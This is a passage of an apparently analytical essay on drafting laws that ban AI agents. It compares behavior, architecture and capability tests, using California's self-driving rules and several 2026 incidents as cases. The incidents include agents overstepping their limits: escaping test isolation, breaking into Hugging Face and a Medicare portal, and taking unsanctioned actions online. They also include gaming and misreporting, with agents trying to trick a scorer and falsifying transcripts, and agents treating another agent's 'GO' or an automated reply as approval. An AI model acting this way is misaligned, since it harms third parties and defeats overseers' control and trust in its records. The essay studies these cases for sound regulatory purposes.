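# Defining prohibited AI agents by behavior, by architecture or by capability

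## Three ways to define a prohibited agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on its surroundings, such as a program that plans a trip, compares flights and buys the ticket. An AI service performs a bounded task on request, such as translating a letter, and then stops. The two often run on the same underlying model, and the argument for treating them differently in law is based on how they cause harm. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent agents, observes that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, for instance by deploying malicious code that a chatbot wrote. An agent can cause harm directly, for instance by hacking a website.

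Someone who accepts that argument may want to ban autonomous agents and keep AI services. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that a large collection of AI services, including services that develop new ones, could provide whatever people hope to get from a single superintelligent agent. His model example is translation, where the system takes in text, produces a translation and is then finished, however much knowledge of the world it uses. But Drexler also treated agents as "a class of service-providing products", so his proposal gives legislators a reason to prefer services without giving them a way to distinguish services from agents.

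A ban on certain AI agents needs a written definition of which agents it covers. Developers need to know whether a product is lawful before they spend money on it, inspectors need to be able to check, and courts need to be able to rule on it. Existing texts offer little to copy. The EU's AI Act defines an "AI system" but not an agent, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), and the 2026 bills that would ban artificial superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across most fields) each define it differently. Mistakes in a definition can also spread to later bills. Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) report in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for people who draft legislation, that legislators reuse definitions from earlier bills, often with little awareness of the assumptions behind them. They add that American agencies now have much less room to fix a bad definition,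 because the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended the rule that courts defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

### What an agent consists of

A model is the trained program, and a system is the product a developer builds around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives GPT-5 and ChatGPT as examples of a model and a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and an execution loop; people who test agents often call it a harness. Much of the difference between a service and an agent lies in the scaffold. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued use models from three families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), which also power ordinary chat products.

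An execution loop is code that calls a model repeatedly, carries out the action named in the model's output and feeds the result back to the model. Without the loop, the same model would answer once and stop. For example, the code might send the model the goal of settling this month's invoices, with a list of available actions. The model returns a line of text that names one of them, such as opening the first invoice. The code opens the invoice, adds its contents to the record so far and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the job is finished or the code reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

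*Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on agents and the law, attributes a system's capacity for real-world harm to its tool permissions and its loop, and gives no weight to the number of models involved. Official definitions, however, often depend on the number of agents. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, which summarises an expert group's work, uses "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents, and *Mind The Gap* criticises the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Commission for similar definitions. A statute that banned "agentic AI" in this sense would not cover a single agent with full access to a bank account.

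Persistent memory is information that a system keeps from one session to the next. A drafter has to specify that the memory is persistent, because almost every language-model product has memory of some kind. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists four kinds: the active conversation, stores that last for one session, long-term stores that outlast the session, and learned patterns of tool use. A ban on "systems with memory" would cover any chatbot that can refer to a user's previous message.

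Definitions of an agent also differ in how much independence they require. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that the system work "with little to no human oversight", while the OECD requires only "a degree of autonomy". A system that waits for a person's approval at every step would probably meet the second definition but not the first. Staufer and colleagues decline to choose among existing definitions. They include a product in their catalogue if it meets four criteria (autonomy, goal complexity, interaction with its environment, and generality), and they define two of these in terms an outsider could check. Goal complexity requires that the product can reliably make at least three tool calls (requests to use outside software) on its own. Interaction requires write access to a computer, so that the product can change things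 as well as read them. These thresholds suit a catalogue because developers lose nothing whether their products are included or left out. Under a ban, a developer would have a strong incentive to ship a product that stops after two calls and lets the customer press a button to start it again.

### An act, an artifact or a potential

A behavior test classifies a system by what it has done, such as making a payment that nobody approved. The prohibition can be in force from the first day and may deter people, but an inspector can't apply the test or show a breach until the act has happened. Adams and colleagues end their handbook by suggesting that some of the most effective laws will regulate behavior, responsibility and harm directly and leave the classification of tools out of the statute. That seems right for harms that a court can remedy with damages or a fine, but it is less attractive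 for irreversible harm.

An architecture test classifies a system by how its developer built or trained it, for instance whether it has a planning loop or persistent memory. The test examines an artifact, which consists of source code, configuration files and training records, so an inspector with access to these can apply it before or after release. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticizes "artifact-centric regulation", which governs technical components and neglects how agents operate in real settings, where tools, permissions and interfaces shape their behavior. How far this criticism applies depends on how broadly the drafter defines the artifact. The configuration files show the permissions that the developer grants, but not those that a customer grants six months later.

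A capability test measures what a system could do, whether or not it has done it. Testers can run one before release by giving the system tasks and recording which ones it completes. The result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's best performance, because too little effort may leave an ability undiscovered. Capability tests appeal to legislators because they can flag a dangerous system that has not yet acted and that contains none of the components listed in an architectural definition.

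The three tests can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI systems from spending a company's money with no person involved, and four products on the market use the same model to handle invoices. In the table, "yes" means the product would be prohibited under that test.

| Product | Behavior test: has it made a payment that no person approved? | Architecture test: does it contain an execution loop and persistent memory? | Capability test on the model alone: could the model take an invoice through to payment if someone added the tools? |
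|---|---|---|---|
| A. A chat window that answers questions about invoices | No | No | Yes |
| B. An execution loop with memory that pays without asking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C. The same loop and memory, with a person approving each payment | No | Yes | Yes |
| D. A tool that drafts one payment on request | No | No | Yes |

The behavior test catches only B, and only after B has made its first payment. Until then, neither B nor C has done anything prohibited. The architecture test catches B and C because both have a loop and a memory. It misses D, although a customer with a little programming skill could use D to rebuild B by writing a script that calls D for every incoming invoice and sends each draft to the bank.

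The capability test prohibits all four products, including a chat window that cannot move money, because it applies to the model alone. An inspector who judged each product as shipped would allow A and D and prohibit B. For C, the inspector would have to decide whether the approval step is part of the product or a setting that the customer can switch off. A capability test therefore needs a further rule on what testers may add or remove before testing. If the rule is that only the model counts, the legislature has in effect banned the model in every product, including the services it meant to keep.

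### What lawyers require of a definition

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, sets out six requirements for legal definitions of AI and traces most of them to principles of EU and US law. A definition must not be over-inclusive, which means it must not cover cases that the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate. This requirement comes from the principle of proportionality. A definition must also not be under-inclusive, because a law that leaves out cases it should cover will not be effective. It must be precise enough to settle clearly whether a given case falls under it, and understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge. These two requirements come from the EU principle of legal certainty and the American vagueness doctrine, under which a statute is invalid if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning", as the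 Supreme Court put it in 1926. The last two requirements, practicability and flexibility, are matters of good legislative practice. A definition is practicable if officials can apply it with little effort using the information they typically have, and flexible if it can accommodate technical progress. Schuett considers only EU and US law and expects other jurisdictions to have further requirements.

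Definitions of "artificial intelligence" do badly on this list. Schuett finds them highly over-inclusive and vague, and he advises legislators to start from the risk that they want to reduce and to define its causes. He sorts the causes into technical approaches ("how it is made"), applications ("what it is used for") and capabilities ("what it can do"), and then asks whether definitions of each kind meet the requirements. His verdicts are these:

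| Requirement | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Fails | Meets | Fails |
| Not under-inclusive | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Precision | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Understandability | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Practicability | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Flexibility | Unknown | Debatable | Meets |

A rule on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the outputs that its developer wants, would be over-inclusive because it would cover game-playing programs. A rule on the ability to manipulate the physical environment would cover vending machines as well as industrial robots. All three kinds of definition are also under-inclusive, because no single method, use or ability accounts for the risk. Schuett therefore recommends combining elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that serve law enforcement and rely on supervised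 learning (training on labelled examples). He expects definitions of artificial general intelligence (systems that match or exceed human performance in a wide range of cognitive tasks) to focus more on capabilities, since nobody can be sure which technical approach would produce such a system. He thinks "generality" is too vague to legislate on and suggests defining abilities that could lead to it, such as recursive self-improvement.

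Schuett's favorable ratings of capabilities on precision and practicability deserve some caution for agents. He rates capabilities as precise because many of them have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a machine can manipulate its physical environment. But whether a model could run an accounts department unattended for a week is a matter of degree, and the evidence has to come from an experiment. He calls capabilities practicable because some of them already have established legal definitions, but those definitions don't establish how to measure the capabilities.

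His categories also overlap only partly with the behavior, architecture and capability tests. "Technical approach" is close to the architecture test, but his examples are all training methods and do not include a loop or memory that a developer adds after training. His "capability" category differs slightly from the capability test. One capability on his list is automated decision-making, which he defines, following European data protection guidance, as the ability to decide without human involvement. He notes that this would exclude systems that only make suggestions while a person takes the final decision. Product B therefore has this capability and product C lacks it, even though both contain the same model and loop. The developer configured C to require approval, which an inspector would establish by reading the code, but this does not change what the model could do without the approval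 step.

"Application" matches none of the three tests, because it refers to a system's intended use and not to anything the system has done. All four invoice products have the same application, so a definition based on application cannot distinguish them. Schuett also has no category for acts, although the idea appears in his argument. He quotes the legal scholars Casey and Lemley, who prefer rules against unsafe driving to rules that decide whether a car with certain autonomous features is a robot.

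### Auditability, evasion and overbreadth

For a ban on agents, the six requirements reduce to three practical criteria. The first, auditability, is how reliably an outside inspector can establish whether a system meets the test. It combines precision, practicability and understandability, since inspectors who disagree about what a word means will not reach the same result. Auditability depends as much on access as on wording. Bank records would show whether product B had paid an invoice without approval, but only the vendor holds the source code that would show a loop, and somebody would have to run trials to establish a capability. Published documents would currently be of little help to an inspector. Staufer and colleagues looked for public safety information in 240 entries across the 30 agents they studied and found none for 135 of them.

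Evasion means changing a system so that it passes the test but remains dangerous. It grows out of under-inclusiveness. Schuett's requirement concerns gaps that a drafter has left, and evasion adds someone with a financial reason to look for them. Flexibility is also relevant, because technical progress can open the same gaps unintentionally. The vendor of product B could delete the product's memory and have the customer's own database keep the same notes. The vendor of C could replace the approval of each payment with one button that approves a month of payments, then argue that a person had approved every one.

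Overbreadth, or over-inclusiveness, means catching systems that the law has no reason to ban, so it depends on the law's purpose. If the purpose is to prevent payments that nobody approved, an architecture test is overbroad because it bans product C, which is harmless and is probably the product a legislature would like B's customers to switch to. If the purpose is to keep companies from holding any system that could pay by itself after a change to one setting, banning C is not overbroad.

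## Self-driving test cars in California under all three tests

California has already had to classify a car that steers, brakes and accelerates by itself while an employee of the company testing it sits at the wheel, ready to take over. The car is much like the invoice product that pays only after a person approves. Whether the car counts as autonomous depends on whether the law defines autonomy by how someone is using the car, by what its maker installed, or by what it could do with nobody watching.

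Section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code sets a capability test. It defines autonomous technology by its "capability to drive a vehicle without the active physical control or monitoring" of a human operator (LegalFina, *Section § 38750*), and an autonomous vehicle as any vehicle with that technology integrated into it. The section excludes driver-assistance systems such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, but only if they cannot, singly or together, drive the car without a person's control or monitoring (LegiScan), so the exclusion also depends on capability.

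The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote testing rules under this section in 2014. The text that Autoblog (2014) published defines the vehicle by its capability but prohibits the act of operating it in "autonomous mode" on public roads without permission. A car is in autonomous mode when its technology is engaged and nobody in the driver's seat has active physical control. This second definition doesn't mention monitoring. A person who watches the road with both hands in their lap is monitoring the car but not physically controlling it. Uber's dispute with the DMV was about such a person.

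### Uber's sixteen cars

Uber put self-driving Volvos on San Francisco streets on 14 December 2016 without a test permit. The DMV sent a letter the same day ordering it to stop until it had one, according to Reuters' *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Twenty other companies already had permits. Uber argued that it did not need a permit because its cars still had a driver, as Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Uber has Removed its Self-driving Cars from San Franciscos Roads* (2016) reports. Reed's *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles* (2016) adds that Uber thought the rules were meant for fully autonomous cars and compared its technology to systems already in dashboards.

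Two days after the letter, Uber refused again and kept the cars running (Reuters, *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat*, 2016). On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber took them off the road. The department said it had issued the registrations improperly because the cars were not marked as test vehicles (Thanawala, *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*, 2016). It also invited Uber to apply for a permit (CapRadio, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*, 2016), and Uber received one in March 2017.

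Uber's argument about the driver relied on a behavior test. None of its cars had driven through San Francisco without someone watching, so none was autonomous by that test. The DMV in effect applied a capability test, looking at the technology on board and treating the driver as a precaution that Uber could remove at any time. An architecture test would also have supported the DMV's position, because the cars had sensors and software built to do all of the driving.

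The statute's wording helped the DMV less than the outcome suggests. A company tests a car because it doesn't yet know whether the car can drive safely alone. If "capability" means present ability to drive safely without a monitor, few cars under test have it, and the rule leaves out the vehicles that a testing permit is for. If it means what the technology is meant to do once it works, the rule covers those vehicles but depends partly on the maker's intentions. American courts have had similar trouble with the word "capacity" in the law on automatic telephone dialers. No court had to choose between these readings of "capability", because Uber backed down after losing its registrations.

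The DMV closed the gap that Uber had pointed to. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) proposed treating a car as being in autonomous mode when its technology performs the driving task "with or without" a person actively monitoring the road. A later version of the rules, quoted in the California DMV's (2025) draft amendments, adds that having a manufacturer's employee as a monitor does not affect whether a car is an autonomous test vehicle. Legislators considered the opposite approach in a 2017–18 bill, AB 1160. Drafts summarized by Legiplex would have defined an autonomous vehicle partly as one that "is operated" without a person's control or monitoring. That was close to Uber's position, and it would have let a company take its car out of the category by putting someone in the driver's seat.

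In the same 2017 document, the DMV said it would not require independent testers to check how well the cars drove. After two workshops on the idea, it had concluded that nobody could write pass/fail criteria that every tester would apply in the same way. The proposed test was meant to assess safety, but a test for classifying cars would face the same difficulty, so California had a capability definition with no agreed way to measure the capability.

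### Levels that the maker assigns

The 2017 proposal also tied the definition to J3016, a standard from SAE International, the engineering society formerly called the Society of Automotive Engineers. The standard sorts driving automation into six levels:

| Level | What the system does while engaged | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
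| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly |
| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in set conditions and brings the car to a safe stop if something fails | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

California treats Levels 3 to 5 as autonomous, so whether a company needs a permit depends on whether its system is above Level 2. The distinction between Levels 2 and 3 depends more on the person's role than on how well the car drives. Under the J3016 standard, a feature's level is based on the roles the manufacturer intended for the person and the system. According to the standard, no complete set of tests could verify that level, because it reflects a design intention.

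Suppose two makers sell cars with the same cameras and software. One tells customers to watch the road at all times, which makes its feature Level 2, and the other tells them they may read until the car alerts them to take over, which makes its feature Level 3. An inspector could drive both cars for a month and find no difference in how they handle traffic. The Level 2 maker has to keep a person at the wheel, but a maker that plans to do so for now anyway loses little by choosing Level 2 and avoids the permit. Under J3016, a Level 4 prototype with a safety driver is still Level 4, so labeling it Level 2 would breach the standard, but the evidence that the label is false would mostly be in the maker's own files.

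The levels also apply to individual features, not whole cars. R Street Institute's *Coalition provides comments on California’s proposed regulations for autonomous vehicles* objected to the DMV's drafts on this ground, citing J3016, under which one vehicle can have several features that operate at different levels. A statute that classifies the vehicle therefore has to specify which feature determines its classification.

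### Tesla's Level 2 service

Tesla now calls its driver-assistance software Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The DMV had rated Tesla's earlier Autopilot as Level 2 by October 2016, according to CleanTechnica (2016), two months before the department rejected Uber's comparison with ordinary dashboard systems. Tesla has kept the Level 2 classification while starting a ride-hailing business. In March 2025 it obtained a charter-carrier permit, which Electrek (2026) describes as the kind any limousine company gets. Its drivers carry paying passengers with the software engaged.

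The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger carriers, then opened a proceeding on autonomous ride services. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, asked it to require carriers using Level 2 cars to file some of the quarterly reports that autonomous services file. Uber, nine years after its own dispute, asked for rules that clearly separated driver assistance from full autonomy. Tesla (2025) opposed both requests in a filing of 17 November. It argued that the reports would "conflate distinct technologies" and give the CPUC large amounts of low-value data, and that advertising law already protected passengers from misleading claims. It also stated that California law excludes vehicles with Level 2 systems from the definition of autonomous vehicles. The exclusion Tesla quotes covers systems that are not capable of driving without a person's control or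 monitoring, and it doesn't mention levels. Tesla's reading therefore holds only if a system designed for supervision is also incapable of driving without it.

A month later the DMV ruled that Tesla's advertising had broken state law. Its announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), says Tesla had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for cars that could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared and "cannot now". An administrative law judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. According to *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing and avoided the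 suspension. The ruling also recorded the DMV's position that the cars were not autonomous, which is the classification Tesla wanted.

The CPUC's staff took the same view of the ride service. The agency's deputy executive director, Pat Tsen, said that the person at the wheel of a Tesla is the driver, not a safety monitor, according to The News Wheel's *Tesla Is Not Running a Robotaxi Service in California, State Regulator Confirms*. Tesla therefore does not have to report trips, stoppages and remote interventions, as Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, must. Armenio's *Tesla Cybercab faces a setback* cites a Reuters finding that Tesla has logged no autonomous test miles with California regulators since 2019. The CPUC has not so far moved to change how it treats Tesla's service. The *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which a commissioner proposed in September, lists permit exemptions and airport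 access among its issues, but not Level 2 services.

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Reuters' *California adopts new rules* (2026). They describe an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at Levels 3 to 5. The reference to a goal covers prototypes that cannot yet drive alone. The *Order to Adopt* also lets the DMV classify a car using any relevant information, including manufacturer demonstrations, reports from other agencies and media sources, so the maker's own description is no longer the only evidence.

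Under this wording, Tesla's old advertisements could also have counted against it as evidence of what it designed its cars to do. They described a system designed to complete trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which the DMV treated as a false statement about what the cars could do. Tesla could reasonably reply that the new definition still requires an "automated driving system". The rules limit that term to systems that meet the description of Levels 3 to 5, and under J3016 the level depends on the role the maker gave the driver. The definition also requires that the vehicle be capable of operating without monitoring, so designing it with that goal is not enough. A maker that consistently calls its product supervised, in its manuals as well as its filings, still has a good chance of staying outside the rules.

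### The monitor in Tempe

The Uber and Tesla arguments both depend on the person at the wheel watching the road. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself, with one Uber employee in the driver's seat whose job was to monitor it. Its sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian.

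In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the probable cause was the employee's failure to monitor the road and the system, because she had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber's supervision of its operators. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, its managers rarely reviewed recordings from the camera pointed at the operator, and it had done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

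Nobody was monitoring the Tempe car in any ordinary sense, yet under the argument Uber had made in California, it was not autonomous because it had a human monitor. A behavior test could have detected the lack of monitoring, but only if someone had checked where the operator was looking as well as the staffing record. Uber had the footage to check this. The problem may get worse as the software improves, since a person who almost never has to intervene has less reason to stay alert. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes owners who let the software handle nearly all of their driving while they remain the legal drivers.

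An AI rule that exempts systems whose actions a person approves has the same weakness. A vendor could satisfy it without changing any software by paying someone to click "approve" several hundred times a day. The log would contain a name and a time for every payment, but an inspector could not tell from it whether that person had looked at any of the invoices. Counting refusals would help only a little, because a good system gives its supervisor few reasons to refuse. California had a similar problem with the reports that companies filed whenever a test car left autonomous mode. The DMV dropped them, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), because they mixed routine and precautionary takeovers with real failures and gave no meaningful insight into safety. A more direct check would be to add false invoices to the queue and see whether the approver catches them. This would make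 it harder to pass off nominal supervision as real, but someone would have to keep running the check after the product went on sale.

California's rules for test cars avoid part of this problem by classifying the car without regard to the person monitoring it. A test car is an autonomous vehicle whether its driver is attentive or asleep. The driver's duties, which the 2026 rules list as watching the road, the car's performance and the driving system, are conditions for using the car lawfully. If the driver neglects them, the company has broken the rules, but the car's classification stays the same. This works because California licenses autonomous test cars instead of banning them. An outright ban on autonomous agents would prohibit the supervised invoice product along with the unsupervised one unless the definition took human approval into account, and then the drafter would have to specify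 how an inspector will establish that the person is paying attention.

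## The Hugging Face break-in and a test based on conduct

California classifies test cars by their design. A legislature could instead define a prohibited AI agent by conduct alone, as one that enters a computer system, or changes anything on it, without approval from a person entitled to give it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing did this, and the published accounts are detailed enough to show how such a rule would have worked.

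The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI had cut them off from the internet and meant to keep them apart. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions, exchanged messages through an internal server, and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The attack ran from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own tests on July 20 and announced this the next day.

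OpenAI then let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, work on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

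Some of this conduct broke only OpenAI's own limits, which OpenAI could have lifted by giving the agents internet access or a way to communicate, as it does in some other tests. But OpenAI could not have authorized what happened at Hugging Face, where agents used other people's login credentials, ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. METR thinks they were mainly looking for clues to how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. This was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer lacked the check they were trying to defeat.

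### Establishing that an agent broke the rule

The break-in is about as clear a breach of the rule as there could be, but an inspector would still need a record of what the agents did. Hugging Face and OpenAI held different parts of that record. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face could not tell which model was behind them. OpenAI had transcripts of each agent's actions and written reasoning, but for a week after the attack it did not connect them to Hugging Face.

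Transcripts are not fully reliable either. METR's team received about 1,300 and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, replacing the command that ran with a different one. The falsifications it found were small experiments, but the team could not rule out subtler ones. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so AI agents did much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and METR is not confident that it would have noticed if they had lied. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond the cuts marked in the report.

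An official inspector would need legal power to obtain what OpenAI handed over voluntarily. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. The threat of a ban could make the evidence harder to get. METR admits that, while editing its report, it was aware that it might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in. A law under which the findings could lead to a ban would discourage developers far more, unless it also required them to keep transcripts and report breaches.

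The inspector then has to compare the record with what the agents had permission to do. ExploitGym's instructions allowed each agent to use only the specified flaw, and METR found reasoning in which agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. Few instructions are that specific. A company might tell an agent to find out what its competitors charge without saying whether it may open an account under a false name on a competitor's website. Treating silence as permission would let a vendor widen an agent's scope by writing vague instructions, but treating it as refusal would mean that almost any useful agent breaks the rule now and then, since people rarely list every step of a job in advance. A reasonable compromise would treat silence as refusal only for systems that belong to someone else.

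The rule must also specify whose approval counts. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent noted in its reasoning that its task did not cover Hugging Face and that it should not do unauthorized harm, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent described this in its reasoning as authorization and carried on. If the rule required only "approval", someone could argue that the second agent had given it. The approval should come from a person with authority over the system that the agent is about to enter. Nobody at OpenAI had that authority over Hugging Face's servers. Even a person's approval may be nominal, as with a safety driver who is looking at a phone.

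### Liability when nobody intended the act

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent had not been trying to break things either and was mapping what it could do (Fortune (2026)).

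Intent matters because computer-crime laws usually apply to a person who meant to gain access or knew they had no right to it. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". Those words would help a prosecutor if a human intruder had written them, but no court can convict a program, and the words do not show that anybody at OpenAI knew what the program was doing.

A legislature could make the company liable for negligence instead, and the evidence against OpenAI would be substantial. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected server after an outage and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been using it for. Its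 software for monitoring agents' reasoning was not running on these tests, and OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that it had tested the isolation and that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. A court would have to decide whether these precautions were reasonable in a field with few settled practices.

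Strict liability would avoid that inquiry, because it holds a company liable for a breach whether or not the company was careless. It suits a rule meant to stop the conduct altogether, and it rewards companies that contain their agents well. But it also applies to companies that took every sensible precaution, and to testers who deliberately provoke bad conduct to find it.

The law must also specify what becomes illegal after a breach. If one breach made a whole model illegal, GPT-5.6 Sol would have become illegal in every product, including ones that only translate letters, because it powered about 5% of the agents involved. If only the running copy that committed the breach became illegal, the ban would achieve very little, since a developer can start another copy within seconds. A middle option is to ban the model together with its scaffold and permissions. OpenAI's findings support treating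 these as a unit. In a test it built after the incident, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production scaffold and instructions. But a vendor could exploit this option by changing one setting after each breach and presenting the result as a new system with no record of breaches.

### The Medicare portal

On June 18, about three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent entered the internal part of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* reports that when the site refused some of the agent's requests, the agent got around the refusals, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said the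 agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but the company had found no evidence of access to patient records (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

The conduct resembled that of the Hugging Face agents on a much smaller scale, but it took far longer to come to light:

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents enter the system | July 11–13 | June 18 |
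| Owner detects the intrusion | Yes, and discloses it on July 16 | No |
| OpenAI identifies its own agents | July 20 | August 11 |
| OpenAI tells the owner | By July 21 | September 10 |
| Time from first access to notice | About 10 days | 84 days |

Nobody noticed the access for 54 days, and OpenAI then knew about it for 30 days before the Australian government did. OpenAI said it spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and it then sent its notice to a public mailbox. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). A conduct rule that relied on victims to complain would have done nothing until September. Such a rule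 would need a reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers the breach, and some duty to look for breaches.

The case also shows how an owner can state the scope without meeting the person instructing the agent. Albanese said that the portal's blocks were telling the agent "no". But the agent was entitled to use the public part of the site, so an inspector would have to find the request at which permitted use ended. That may take judgment, since a website can also reject requests when it is overloaded.

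Australia has set up a task force to examine whether anyone broke the law and whether the law is fit for AI systems of this kind. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". A rule that made any unapproved access grounds for a ban would treat this case the same as the attack on Hugging Face.

### Testing conduct before release

Regulators could require developers to test an agent before a breach occurs, by putting it in situations where breaking the rule would help it finish a task and counting how often it breaks the rule. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published two such results, one of which it obtained by accident.

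In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the actions in its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the person who reviewed it. The reviewer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

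AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the task look impossible within its limits. The prompt listed the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not, but OpenAI points out that it did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. A vendor defending such an agent would rely on that omission.

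These runs also make it harder to decide whom to hold liable. AISI operated the agents, so a law aimed at operators would have penalized a government body for a safety test, while a law aimed at developers would have penalized Anthropic and OpenAI for configurations they do not sell.

AISI ran its second test in a simulation that could not affect live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install.) The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI tested Astra before its release, again with the filters off,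 and gave it a summary of earlier failed attempts.

Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI clarified in the instructions that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and Astra sometimes took this as approval and proceeded, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Counting requests for permission would make Astra look like the most obedient of the three models.

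### What a clean record proves

GPT-5.5 completed no attacks in AISI's simulation, but a clean record doesn't establish that the true rate is zero. Suppose that a system breaks the rule in a fraction *p* of its runs and that the runs are independent of one another. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* runs in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a completely clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

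(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

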